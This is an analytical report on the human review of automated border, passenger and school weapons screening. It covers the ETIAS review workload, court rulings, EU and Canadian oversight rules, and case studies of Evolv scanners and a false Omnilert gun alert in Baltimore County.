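The Central Unit has more than 200 staff and will work day and night, according to Frontex's *ETIAS Central Unit*. Not all of them will check matches, because the unit also helps travellers and airlines, corrects data and writes the risk indicators. If 100 of them each spend 2,000 hours a year checking matches and 30 million people apply, reviewers would have about 13 minutes per case with 3% of applications producing a match, and eight minutes with 5%.

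That difference is within the range of official expectations. EUbusiness reported an earlier estimate that about 5% of applications would produce a match. The Central Unit would clear 3–4% of all applications after checking the data, and the remaining 1–2% would go to national units. On those figures, the Central Unit would clear 60–80% of matches as false or otherwise harmless, and its check would delay those applicants by at most half a day if the unit kept to its limit.

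The workload will also be uneven. The consumer group Which? expects an authorisation to last three years, or until the passport expires, so a rush of first applications would lead to a rush of renewals three years later. A unit staffed for an average month could miss its 12-hour limit for weeks during a rush.

Nobody can yet say whether the limits are realistic, because ETIAS has not started. It was due to launch in the last quarter of 2026. In August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay, and Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date in mid-October. The Commission told Which? only that it would set a date "once all conditions are in place".

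One of those conditions is a working Entry/Exit System, the EU's new border register, which takes visitors' fingerprints and photographs. Registration takes a few seconds to a few minutes per person, but it has caused long queues and missed flights at some airports. PAX News, a travel trade outlet, cited a Financial Times report that officials wanted to fix the register before adding another system, and that ETIAS had its own IT problems. The automated part of the compromise has therefore caused the longest delay so far, as it did with Canada's screening software and the American clearance system.

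Legal work on ETIAS is also unfinished. *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, cites a March 2026 report in which Frontex warned of a growing risk that the system's data protection assessment would not be ready. Frontex partly blamed the Commission, which had not issued legal guidance due in 2024. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, has challenged Belgium's rules for applying ETIAS. It argues that they define a security risk so broadly that officials could use applicants' data for almost anything.

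### What the ETIAS reviewer may decide

In some cases, ETIAS reviewers will have little to decide. The national unit must refuse an application if the applicant is the subject of an alert refusing entry to the EU, or uses a passport that the EU's police database lists as lost or stolen. A traveller who reported a passport stolen and later found it would be refused, whatever the explanation, unless someone had removed the entry. Human review protects travellers from mix-ups of names or numbers, but not from outdated records.

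Reviewers have more freedom with risk indicators. The Central Unit checks only whether the applicant fits the indicator. The national unit must then assess the applicant individually, and the law forbids it to decide automatically because of a match. The assessing official must record the reasons, and the system records the official's identity.

These safeguards matter because an indicator can be wrong about everyone it describes. According to Statewatch, the guidance board that advises Frontex on fundamental rights has warned against using nationality or city of residence as indicators because they can stand in for race. Its example was a traveller from Detroit, where most residents are Black. A reviewer can confirm that the applicant lives in Detroit, and that the match is therefore correct, without learning whether the applicant is dangerous.

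No reviewer looks at the 97% of applicants whom the system approves. The duty of review therefore doesn't apply to a dangerous applicant who matches no record in the databases, so the accuracy of the databases matters more to security than the quality of the review.

### Names on a passenger list

A similar duty already applies to air travel in Europe. Airlines send their booking data to a police unit in each country, normally a day or two before departure and again when boarding closes. Software compares the passengers with police databases and with preset criteria for suspicious travel. A 2016 EU directive requires a person to review each match individually, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains.

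The Ligue des droits humains challenged this system too. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive in June 2022 but interpreted it narrowly. The court said in its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), that fundamental rights limit these powers to what is "strictly necessary". For instance, countries may not collect the data on all flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

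The ruling also requires governments to set clear, precise and objective criteria for officials to verify a match, according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary. Afterwards, the people affected must be able to learn enough to decide whether to go to court. The judges also ruled out using AI to set the criteria for suspicious travel, Statewatch notes, because people can't effectively challenge a decision if nobody can explain why the software selected them. Without that explanation, a reviewer would also struggle to judge whether the software was right.

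Human review can remove most of the matches that software produces. German police computers produced 111,588 matches in 2019, and only 1,960, fewer than one in 50, remained after officials had checked them, according to *Passenger data at German police many matches but far fewer hits* (2021). Many names have similar spellings, and airline data often lack a date of birth, so the software can't tell two people with the same name apart. In 2020, when far fewer people flew, it still produced 78,179 matches.

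Without human review, false matches might have given German police almost 110,000 mistaken reasons to stop someone at an airport. If each check took five minutes, reviewing all the year's matches would have taken about 9,300 hours, the full-time work of five people. Passengers would rarely notice, because officials can do much of the work before the plane lands. Adding a date of birth to every booking would probably have removed many of the false matches more cheaply than human review.

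The campaign network EDRi, by contrast, considers such errors ample evidence that the method is unsuitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime. Its *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* points out that the court itself cited a Commission finding that the software wrongly identified five out of six people.

A test that is right about one flagged person in six is doing very well when threats are rare. By comparison, the software that approved American clearances was right about only one flagged file in 6,107. The two figures measure different things, however, because a passenger match can survive review if the name belongs to the right person, even if that person is no threat. EDRi's objection is stronger if it concerns what happens after review, because neither the European nor the German figure measures how many confirmed matches led to an arrest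 or prevented a crime.

The German figure, which implies that more than 98% of matches were wrong, differs from the European one. Countries use different databases and may count several matches for one passenger, so the gap doesn't show that German software was worse. The figures also don't show whether reviewers wrongly dismissed some real suspects, because an official who rejected every match would remove all the false ones too.

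### European and Canadian rules on oversight

The EU's 2024 AI Act extends the duty of oversight beyond passenger lists to many border and migration tools, which it classes as high-risk. These include tools that assess the danger a traveller poses, help officials examine visa and asylum applications, or identify people at a border. The high-risk class excludes software that only verifies travel documents.

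Under the Act, suppliers must design a high-risk system so that a person can oversee it. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer should also stay aware of automation bias. An agency that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If software identifies someone at a distance by their face, two people must separately confirm the identification. National or EU law can waive this rule at borders if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

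These duties are not yet in force for border tools. An amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of high-risk uses. According to Statewatch, the Act gives large EU databases operating before 2 August 2027 until at least the end of 2030 to comply. ETIAS would qualify for this later deadline if it launched in early 2027, even though its developers have said that it may use AI.

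Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, adopted in 2019, bases the duty of human review on how serious a decision's effects are. It covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them. Before using such a tool, a department answers a questionnaire that places it on one of four levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects to irreversible, perpetual ones. The software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels people must take part at specific points in the process and make the final decision.

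This approach saves staff time where an error would do little harm, whereas a uniform rule would require as much effort for a parking permit as for a deportation. Its weakness is that the department scores its own tool and has a reason to prefer a lower level if it is short of staff. The government publishes the questionnaires, so outsiders can at least dispute the answers.

The European and Canadian rules cover in some detail who should be in charge, but neither sets a minimum time for a review. An agency could therefore train its staff properly and give them full authority to overrule the software, but still expect them to finish a case every 30 seconds.

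### When a rating decides how hard an officer looks

The British Home Office used a tool of this kind for several years, with a human deciding every case. Its "streaming tool" rated visa applications green, amber or red, using nationality among other factors. Officers spent less time on applications rated low-risk and examined the others more closely. The Home Office maintained that the tool only allocated work and that officers made the decisions.

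The time saved can be large. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications, each needing 20 minutes. If officers spend only five minutes on the 700 that the tool rates green, the total falls from 333 hours to 158. The office could then finish more than twice as many cases on the same budget, and most applicants would get their answers sooner.

But the rating also affects what officers find. Suppose 10% of applications from each of two nationalities have a defect that justifies refusal. Officers take a quick look at the first group's applications and notice 40% of the defects, but take a longer look at the second group's and notice 90%. They will refuse 4% of the first group and 9% of the second, although defects are equally common in both. If the Home Office then uses refusals to update its ratings, the second nationality will seem more than twice as risky, and its applicants will keep getting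 the longer look.

Each refusal in this example is correct, so a supervisor who reviewed the refused files would find nothing wrong. The supervisor would see the unfairness only by comparing those files with the defective applications that officers approved after a quick look, which nobody has a reason to reopen.

Britain's chief inspector of borders warned in 2017 that the ratings could in effect become the decisions. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, later took the Home Office to court, arguing that the tool discriminated by nationality and reinforced its own bias. The Home Office stopped using it in August 2020, before a hearing, and promised a redesign but did not accept the allegations. The court therefore never ruled on whether the officers had been a real check.

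Canada's border agency, CBSA, has used a comparable score at land crossings since 2025. The Traveller Compliance Indicator draws on records of past crossings to estimate how likely a traveller is to be breaking the rules. CBSA's main safeguard is that the officer at the booth, informed by the score, decides whether to let the traveller through or order a longer inspection. An unnecessary inspection does less harm than a wrong visa refusal, since the traveller usually loses only a few hours.

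Researchers doubt that the officer is enough of a safeguard, because the records behind such a score reflect where officers have looked before. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran a crime-forecasting program on police drug records from Oakland, California. It would have sent police back to neighbourhoods they already patrolled heavily, although survey estimates suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread across the city. Border officers find most hidden goods in the cars they search, so a smuggler they wave through goes into the records as a law-abiding traveller.

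An officer who has perhaps a minute with each car can't easily correct this. The score appears early in the conversation, and a nervous answer may sound more suspicious from a driver with a high score. Officers could resist that influence by making a provisional choice before they see the score, which would add a few seconds per car.

CBSA could test the score itself by inspecting a random sample of travellers, whatever their score. If one traveller in 100 was breaking a rule, a sample of 10,000 would include about 100 offenders, enough to see whether they had higher scores than the others. At 20 minutes each, the inspections would take about 3,300 hours of staff time. They would also delay about 9,900 innocent people, though every traveller would be equally likely to be chosen.

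### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule a tool, and others require meaningful human input. Green objects to all of them, first citing evidence that people follow algorithms' bad advice, overrule their good advice, and can't reliably tell the two apart.

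If that is so, a rule that requires oversight gives the public less protection than it is supposed to. It can also make matters worse, because a government that could not defend a flawed tool on its merits can point to the officer who has the last word. When the tool makes a mistake, that officer takes the blame instead of the managers who bought it and the company that sold it. Green concludes that such rules can legitimise tools that agencies should never have adopted.

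The British streaming tool fits this argument well, because the Home Office based its defence of the tool on the officers' role. The American student programme does too, because officials cited a case-by-case review that had allowed a few minutes for each match.

Green wants to keep people in the process. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it as intended. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

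The German passenger matches are one reason to think that Green's first premise is too broad. Reviewers removed more than 98% of the matches, and most of those removals were probably correct, given how poor the airline data were. A police official with a passenger's date of birth had information that the software lacked. Much of the evidence that people defer to machines comes instead from tasks like judging a blurred aircraft or a crowded X-ray image, in which the person has little to go on except the same picture.

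Evidence from outside security screening supports this reply. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania whose staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds for doubt. The study covered only one office, and staff still followed some of the wrong scores.

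Defenders of oversight can also argue that it has no ready replacement. Public review of a screening tool takes time and may be impossible if attackers could exploit what it reveals. Dropping the duty of human confirmation would leave travellers subject to automated decisions that no person had reviewed. When a named official must write down the reasons for a decision, as under ETIAS, a court can at least question the official and read those reasons.

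Green could accept most of this. The replies show that review can work when the reviewer has better information than the machine, and Green asks only that agencies prove this for their own tools. Secrecy seriously hinders public approval, but it is a weak excuse for not testing, since auditors with security clearances could examine the results. The disagreement is about who has the burden of proof while evidence is missing. Common sense and the German figures support going ahead with human review of name matches, but an agency using risk scores should have to show that its officers can recognise a bad score, because nobody can look up the right answer.

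### What a reviewer needs

Time is the easiest requirement to measure. A reviewer who needs ten minutes to read a file but gets eight must skip something, probably the parts the machine did not highlight. Before launch, agencies can time a sample of careful reviews, multiply the average by the expected number of matches, and hire enough reviewers to cover the total. If they can't afford the staff, raising the threshold for a match would be more honest than shortening each review, though more weak warnings would go unreviewed.

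More time helps only if the reviewer can use it to learn something. The best source is often the applicant, who knows whether a criminal charge was dismissed or a missing passport was later found. ETIAS lets reviewers ask the applicant, and the ten days allowed for a reply account for most of the extra wait. An agency can limit the delay by asking only when the answer could change the result. It could also let people who expect trouble, such as those with a common name, supply extra details when they apply.

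A reviewer must also be free to disagree. Under ETIAS, the national unit must refuse an applicant if another country that it consulted gives a negative opinion, even if its own staff disagree. It may overrule Europol if it records why. Informal pressure can be as strong as a rule. If clearing a flagged traveller requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval, while refusing requires one click, a hurried official will refuse more often than the evidence warrants. Requiring equal explanation for both choices would remove that bias but take some extra time.

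Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong, and passport officers rarely find out, however long they serve. The Central Unit's annual report will give the numbers of automatic approvals, manual approvals and refusals, but these totals can't show how many refusals were mistaken. Appeals reveal some mistakes if applicants learn why they were refused, so the informed redress that the court requires could improve reviewers' work as well as protect travellers.

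Agencies could check reviewers' accuracy without waiting for appeals by mixing invented cases with known answers into the queue, as airports do with images of fictitious bombs, and telling each reviewer the result. Some cases would contain a false match and others a real one, so a reviewer who approved or rejected everything would not score well. In the earlier example, with 900,000 matches a year and 13 minutes for each, adding test cases equal to 1% of the workload would take about 2,000 hours a year, or one more full-time reviewer in a team of 100.

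## Does automation still save money once alarms and errors are counted?

Automation saves money when a machine removes more work than its alarms create and its errors cost less than the wages it saves. An agency can use its own records to compare the hours of work removed and created. The cost of errors is harder to add up because people outside the agency bear most of it.

### Who pays for what

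| Cost | Who pays | Does it appear in the agency's budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and upkeep | The agency, an airport or whoever provides a grant | Partly |
| Staff who view images or read files | The agency | Yes |
| Alarm resolution | The agency, and sometimes the police | Partly |
| Waiting | Travellers, pupils, applicants, airlines and employers | No |
| Harm to people wrongly flagged | Those people, and the agency if they win damages | Only after a lawsuit |
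| Missed threats | Victims and the public | Rarely |

The buyer may not even pay for the equipment. The Hempfield Area School District in Pennsylvania is buying $121,000 of weapons detectors for its five elementary schools, with a federal grant covering the full cost, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026). A district that pays nothing for detectors has little reason to ask whether they are worth the money.

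Derry Area, another Pennsylvania district, added six detectors at $20,000 to $25,000 each, a "one-time expense" according to WPXI's *Derry Area School District adds 6 weapon detection systems* (2026). But the detectors also need staff. If two people stood beside each one for an hour on each of 180 school days, at $20 an hour, their time would cost about $43,000 a year, and the total would exceed the purchase price after about three years. If the schools use existing staff, payroll won't change, but those people will have less time for other work.

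Ralph Clark, chief executive of SoundThinking, argues in Security Management's *Why Traditional Checkpoints Could Be Increasing Your Enterprise Risk* that agencies judge screening by what it detects and leave out queues, confrontations, complaints and the staff time spent on false alarms. Clark has an interest in making checkpoints look expensive because SoundThinking sells a weapons detector and he promotes technology that screens people without stopping them. His argument still applies to any detector that raises false alarms, including SoundThinking's own.

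### The break-even alarm share

Staff time is the easiest cost to calculate:

labour hours = cases × (viewing seconds + alarm share × resolution seconds) / 3,600.

Viewing seconds are the time an officer spends viewing each case, and resolution seconds are the extra time spent on each flagged case. Suppose an airport screens 1,000,000 bags. Officers could view each image for 10 seconds and search 3% of the bags for 120 seconds each. Or a machine could clear bags without an officer seeing them, and staff would search every bag that raised an alarm.

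| Arrangement | Viewing time per bag | Share of bags searched | Labour hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers view every image | 10 seconds | 3% | 3,778 |
| Machine with few alarms | none | 5% | 1,667 |
| Machine with many alarms | none | 12% | 4,000 |

The machine breaks even when it alarms on about 11.3% of bags. That is the 3% officers would have searched anyway, plus 8.3%, which is the 10 seconds of viewing saved per bag divided by the 120 seconds each search takes. If each search took 240 seconds, the break-even share would fall to 7.2%, because every extra alarm would take twice as long to resolve while the viewing time saved stayed the same.

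An airport with the 12% machine could still save time by having an officer look at each flagged image before anyone opens the bag. If each look took 20 seconds and half of the flagged bags were cleared, the total would fall from 4,000 hours to 2,667. But officers would sometimes clear a bag with a bomb in it, as they did in the experiments with alarms.

The formula counts only time spent on cases, so it leaves out the hours that officers spend waiting in the lane between alarms.

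### Small changes that reverse the ranking

Suppose staff time costs $40 an hour and the machine costs $60,000 per million bags, including upkeep. If 5% of bags set off an alarm, the machine saves about $84,400 in wages per million bags, for a net saving of about $24,400. An agency's budget would show this net figure.

The machine also delays travellers, because it sends 20,000 more bags to be searched than the officers would. If each extra search holds up the bag's owner for six minutes, including the wait for a free officer, travellers lose 2,000 hours in total.

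A similar calculation covers missed threats. Suppose one bag in a billion contains a bomb, and a missed bomb costs $1 billion in lives and damage. For each percentage point that the machine's detection rate falls below the officers', the expected cost of screening a million bags then rises by $10,000.

| Change to the example | Machine's net saving |
|---|---|
| Wages and equipment only | $24,400 |
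| Travellers' time counted at $10 an hour | $4,400 |
| Travellers' time counted at $15 an hour | –$5,600 |
| Detection rate 2 points below the officers' | $4,400 |
| Detection rate 3 points below the officers' | –$5,600 |

The officers become cheaper than the machine if an hour is valued at $15 instead of $10, or if the gap in detection is three points instead of two. But if viewing images is the slowest step in the lane, removing it could save each owner up to ten seconds, or about 2,800 hours in total. That is more than the 2,000 hours lost to extra searches, so a higher value of time would then favour the machine.

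The value of a percentage point of detection is much less certain than the value of an hour. If one bag in 100 million contained a bomb, each point of detection lost would cost $100,000, and a gap of a quarter of a point would cancel the saving. Nobody knows the rate that precisely, but an agency can calculate how large a gap in detection would cancel its saving and then check whether its tests could reveal a gap of that size.

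### Scanners sold as faster and cheaper

Evolv sells a walk-through weapons scanner called Express to schools, stadiums and hospitals. It advertised that people would not need to empty their pockets and that customers would spend 70% less on labour than with metal detectors. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv had misrepresented the labour savings and the scanner's speed and accuracy. Express was then in more than 800 schools in 40 states.

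Whether a scanner could save 70% of staff time depends largely on how often it sounds an alarm. Suppose staff at a metal detector spend 10 seconds on each pupil and another 20 seconds on the one in five who sets it off, an average of 14 seconds per pupil. A scanner that needed staff only after an alarm, for the same 20 seconds, would save at least 70% of that time if it stopped no more than 21% of pupils, but only 29% if it stopped half of them.

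In October 2022, one school's scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. Officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%, according to the FTC. At that rate, if 1,000 pupils arrived in half an hour, staff would have 500 alarms to resolve. If each alarm took 20 seconds, the school would need six people to resolve them in that time.

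In 2023 Evolv introduced a scanner setting meant to detect more knives. The company told customers that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that they might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. The FTC noted in its complaint that this made the system more like an ordinary metal detector, which costs less.

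Laptops are a particular problem because so many pupils carry them. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* cites an investigation by the broadcaster NBC 5, which counted more than 85,000 false alarms on laptops between August 2023 and April 2024. The scanners found five knives in that time. At 30 seconds per alarm, staff would have spent about 700 hours on laptops, or about 140 hours for each knife. We can't calculate a false alarm rate without the number of people screened.

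The FTC also alleged that Evolv had removed negative findings from an outside test of its scanners, publishing 25 pages of a 52-page report. If so, schools that tried to compare the scanner with a metal detector had incomplete evidence.

The proposed settlement let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It also barred Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, speed and labour costs. Because the parties settled, the FTC did not have to prove its allegations at trial. Evolv's Ellenbogen said the agreement allowed the company to "move forward without distraction", according to TipRanks' *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*.

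### Thirty days in the New York subway

In the summer of 2024, New York police tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The 2,749 scans detected 12 knives and no guns, and set off 118 false alarms, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*.

The police reported a false positive rate of 4.29%, while an opinion piece from Roosevelt House, a public policy institute in New York, put it at 90%. The figures differ because the police reported roughly the false alarm rate, whereas the opinion piece gave the share of alarms that were false. The positive predictive value was therefore about 9%. The true value may be lower, because the police would not say whether the 12 knives included pocket knives that riders may legally carry.

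The trial found no guns, but that is poor evidence that it was "objectively a failure", as the Legal Aid Society called it. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would have had a 76% chance of finding none in so few scans. Riders could also refuse the search, so anyone with a gun could easily avoid it.

The trial could have measured labour much better than detection, but the police did not disclose how many officers each scanner needed, how long a scan took or how many riders refused. ArcaMax reports an average of about 91 scans a day. With just two officers working eight hours a day, each scan would have used more than ten minutes of police time, most of it spent waiting for the next rider. With so few riders, a lower false alarm rate would have saved almost nothing.

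The Roosevelt House piece estimated that scanners for the subway would cost $22.6 million a year, excluding the salaries of the officers who would operate them. Those salaries could exceed the cost of the scanners.

### Evolv since 2024

Customers are still buying from Evolv, which added 70 in the second quarter of 2026 and now sells bag screening as well, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). In November the Evolv system at McKinney High School in Texas detected a gun, and a student faced charges, according to WBAP's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026).

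Finding one gun shows that the scanner can work, but not how many guns it misses. Sales are also weak evidence of savings, since a school may buy a scanner to deter weapons or reassure parents even if it costs more to run.

In April 2026 Evolv agreed to pay $15 million to investors who accused it of misleading the market about its main product and testing. The settlement is about 9% of the investors' estimated maximum damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). Kessler Topaz's *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action* reports that the court gave preliminary approval on 16 April.

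Some schools have stopped using other detectors. Hempfield Area High School had agreed to help train Wi-AI, a weapons detector from a Carnegie Mellon University spinout. The school switched the system off after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

### The snack bag in Baltimore County

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches the footage of existing security cameras for guns. Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland have a three-year, $2.6 million contract for the system, which covers 9,500 cameras, according to a state inspector general's report described by The Banner. That is about $90 per camera a year. No school district could pay people to watch that many cameras, so the software does work that otherwise wouldn't be done.

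AI detection can also find real guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a system in one district that identified six.

Omnilert's own staff review alerts before they reach the schools. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that they filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they passed on required the police. Fewer than one flag in 2,500 therefore required the police. Matthews notes that some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were errors.

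On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes what happened next.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
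| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and to the reflective object in it. According to the students' later lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that the object was a gun. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police.

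The district had given its school safety department the job of deciding whether to call the police, and the officials who reviewed the alert recognised the mistake within two minutes. Other staff, including the principal, received alerts and cancellations only for information, but the principal acted on the alert anyway.

The principal told the inspector general that she had opened the link in the alert, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators concluded that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. According to the lawsuit, she had sent the school's police officer a screenshot from the original alert. Officers came in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

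Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports that, according to the lawsuit, at least six police cars and eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered the four boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon.

If everyone had followed the cancellation, resolving this alarm would have taken three officials about two minutes each. Poor communication caused the further harm, most of it to Allen and his friends. A month later, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where he had been sitting, his grandfather told The Banner.

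Allen is Black, and his grandfather also believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, because the software considers the moving object and not the person's race. But software without information about race can still make more mistakes with some people's images, and only a comparison of error rates would show whether this software does. The grandfather also doubts the principal's decision, which the software did not make.

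### What the company and the officials say

Omnilert and the district said at the time that the technology was working as intended. According to Matthews, the company reasoned that the system had detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. This is a fair description of the software, but the company's reviewers also missed the mistake.

The district and the police acknowledged problems with how the cancelled alert was handled. The district retrained administrators in November 2025 and accepted the inspector general's recommendations, including to reconsider how many people receive alerts and to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. It also says the system has provided valuable information in other incidents. The police defended their response, while body-camera footage showed officers second-guessing the alert, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second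 guessing AI alert*.

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and an order stopping the schools from using the system until they have adequate procedures. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their complaint that officials introduced the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". Omnilert said it was reviewing the lawsuit and was "truly sorry for the fear" the students and their families felt, according to *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The court has not ruled on the allegations.

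Making the software less sensitive would reduce such alarms, but it could also miss more guns. Matthews reports that a student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has also sued Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to identify the handgun. The student blames undisclosed limits on what the software can detect, such as those caused by poor lighting and distance. If the allegation is true, the victims and their families bore the harm from that miss, which would not be counted in the cost of running the cameras.

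### What to measure before and after

Before it buys anything, an agency should measure its current viewing time per case, the share of cases that staff search, and the full time each search takes, including any work by the police. It can then calculate its break-even alarm share and ask the supplier for evidence that the machine's alarm share will stay below that level.

The comparison should use the same sites and cover both busy and quiet periods. If possible, the agency should choose at random which days to use the machine, so that the effects of a school holiday or a staff shortage aren't mistaken for the machine's. It should also count every hour that staff spend at the machine, even when no alarm sounds, which would have made the New York trial far more useful.

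The agency should measure waiting time from when a person joins the queue until they are free to go. It should report times separately for the slowest tenth of people and for those who set off a false alarm. Recording complaints and confrontations, as Clark suggests, would capture some of the costs that waiting times don't measure.

To compare detection, testers should carry the same concealed objects through both arrangements. If officers find 90% of the objects and a machine finds 87.6%, the gap cancels the saving in the bag example. The agency would need about 2,700 tests of each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A single school can't do that, but a regulator or a group of districts could share the work.

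Once the machine is in use, the agency should repeat the measurements whenever anyone changes the machine's sensitivity or updates its software. The school that raised its scanner's sensitivity after a missed knife also changed its staffing needs.

Records of false alarms should include what happened to the person as well as how long the alarm took to resolve. Kenwood's alert would look like a success in any record that stopped at 7:06 p.m. *Omnilert*, a page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers. A district could also send practice alerts, cancel them, and time how long each cancellation takes to reach everyone who saw the original.
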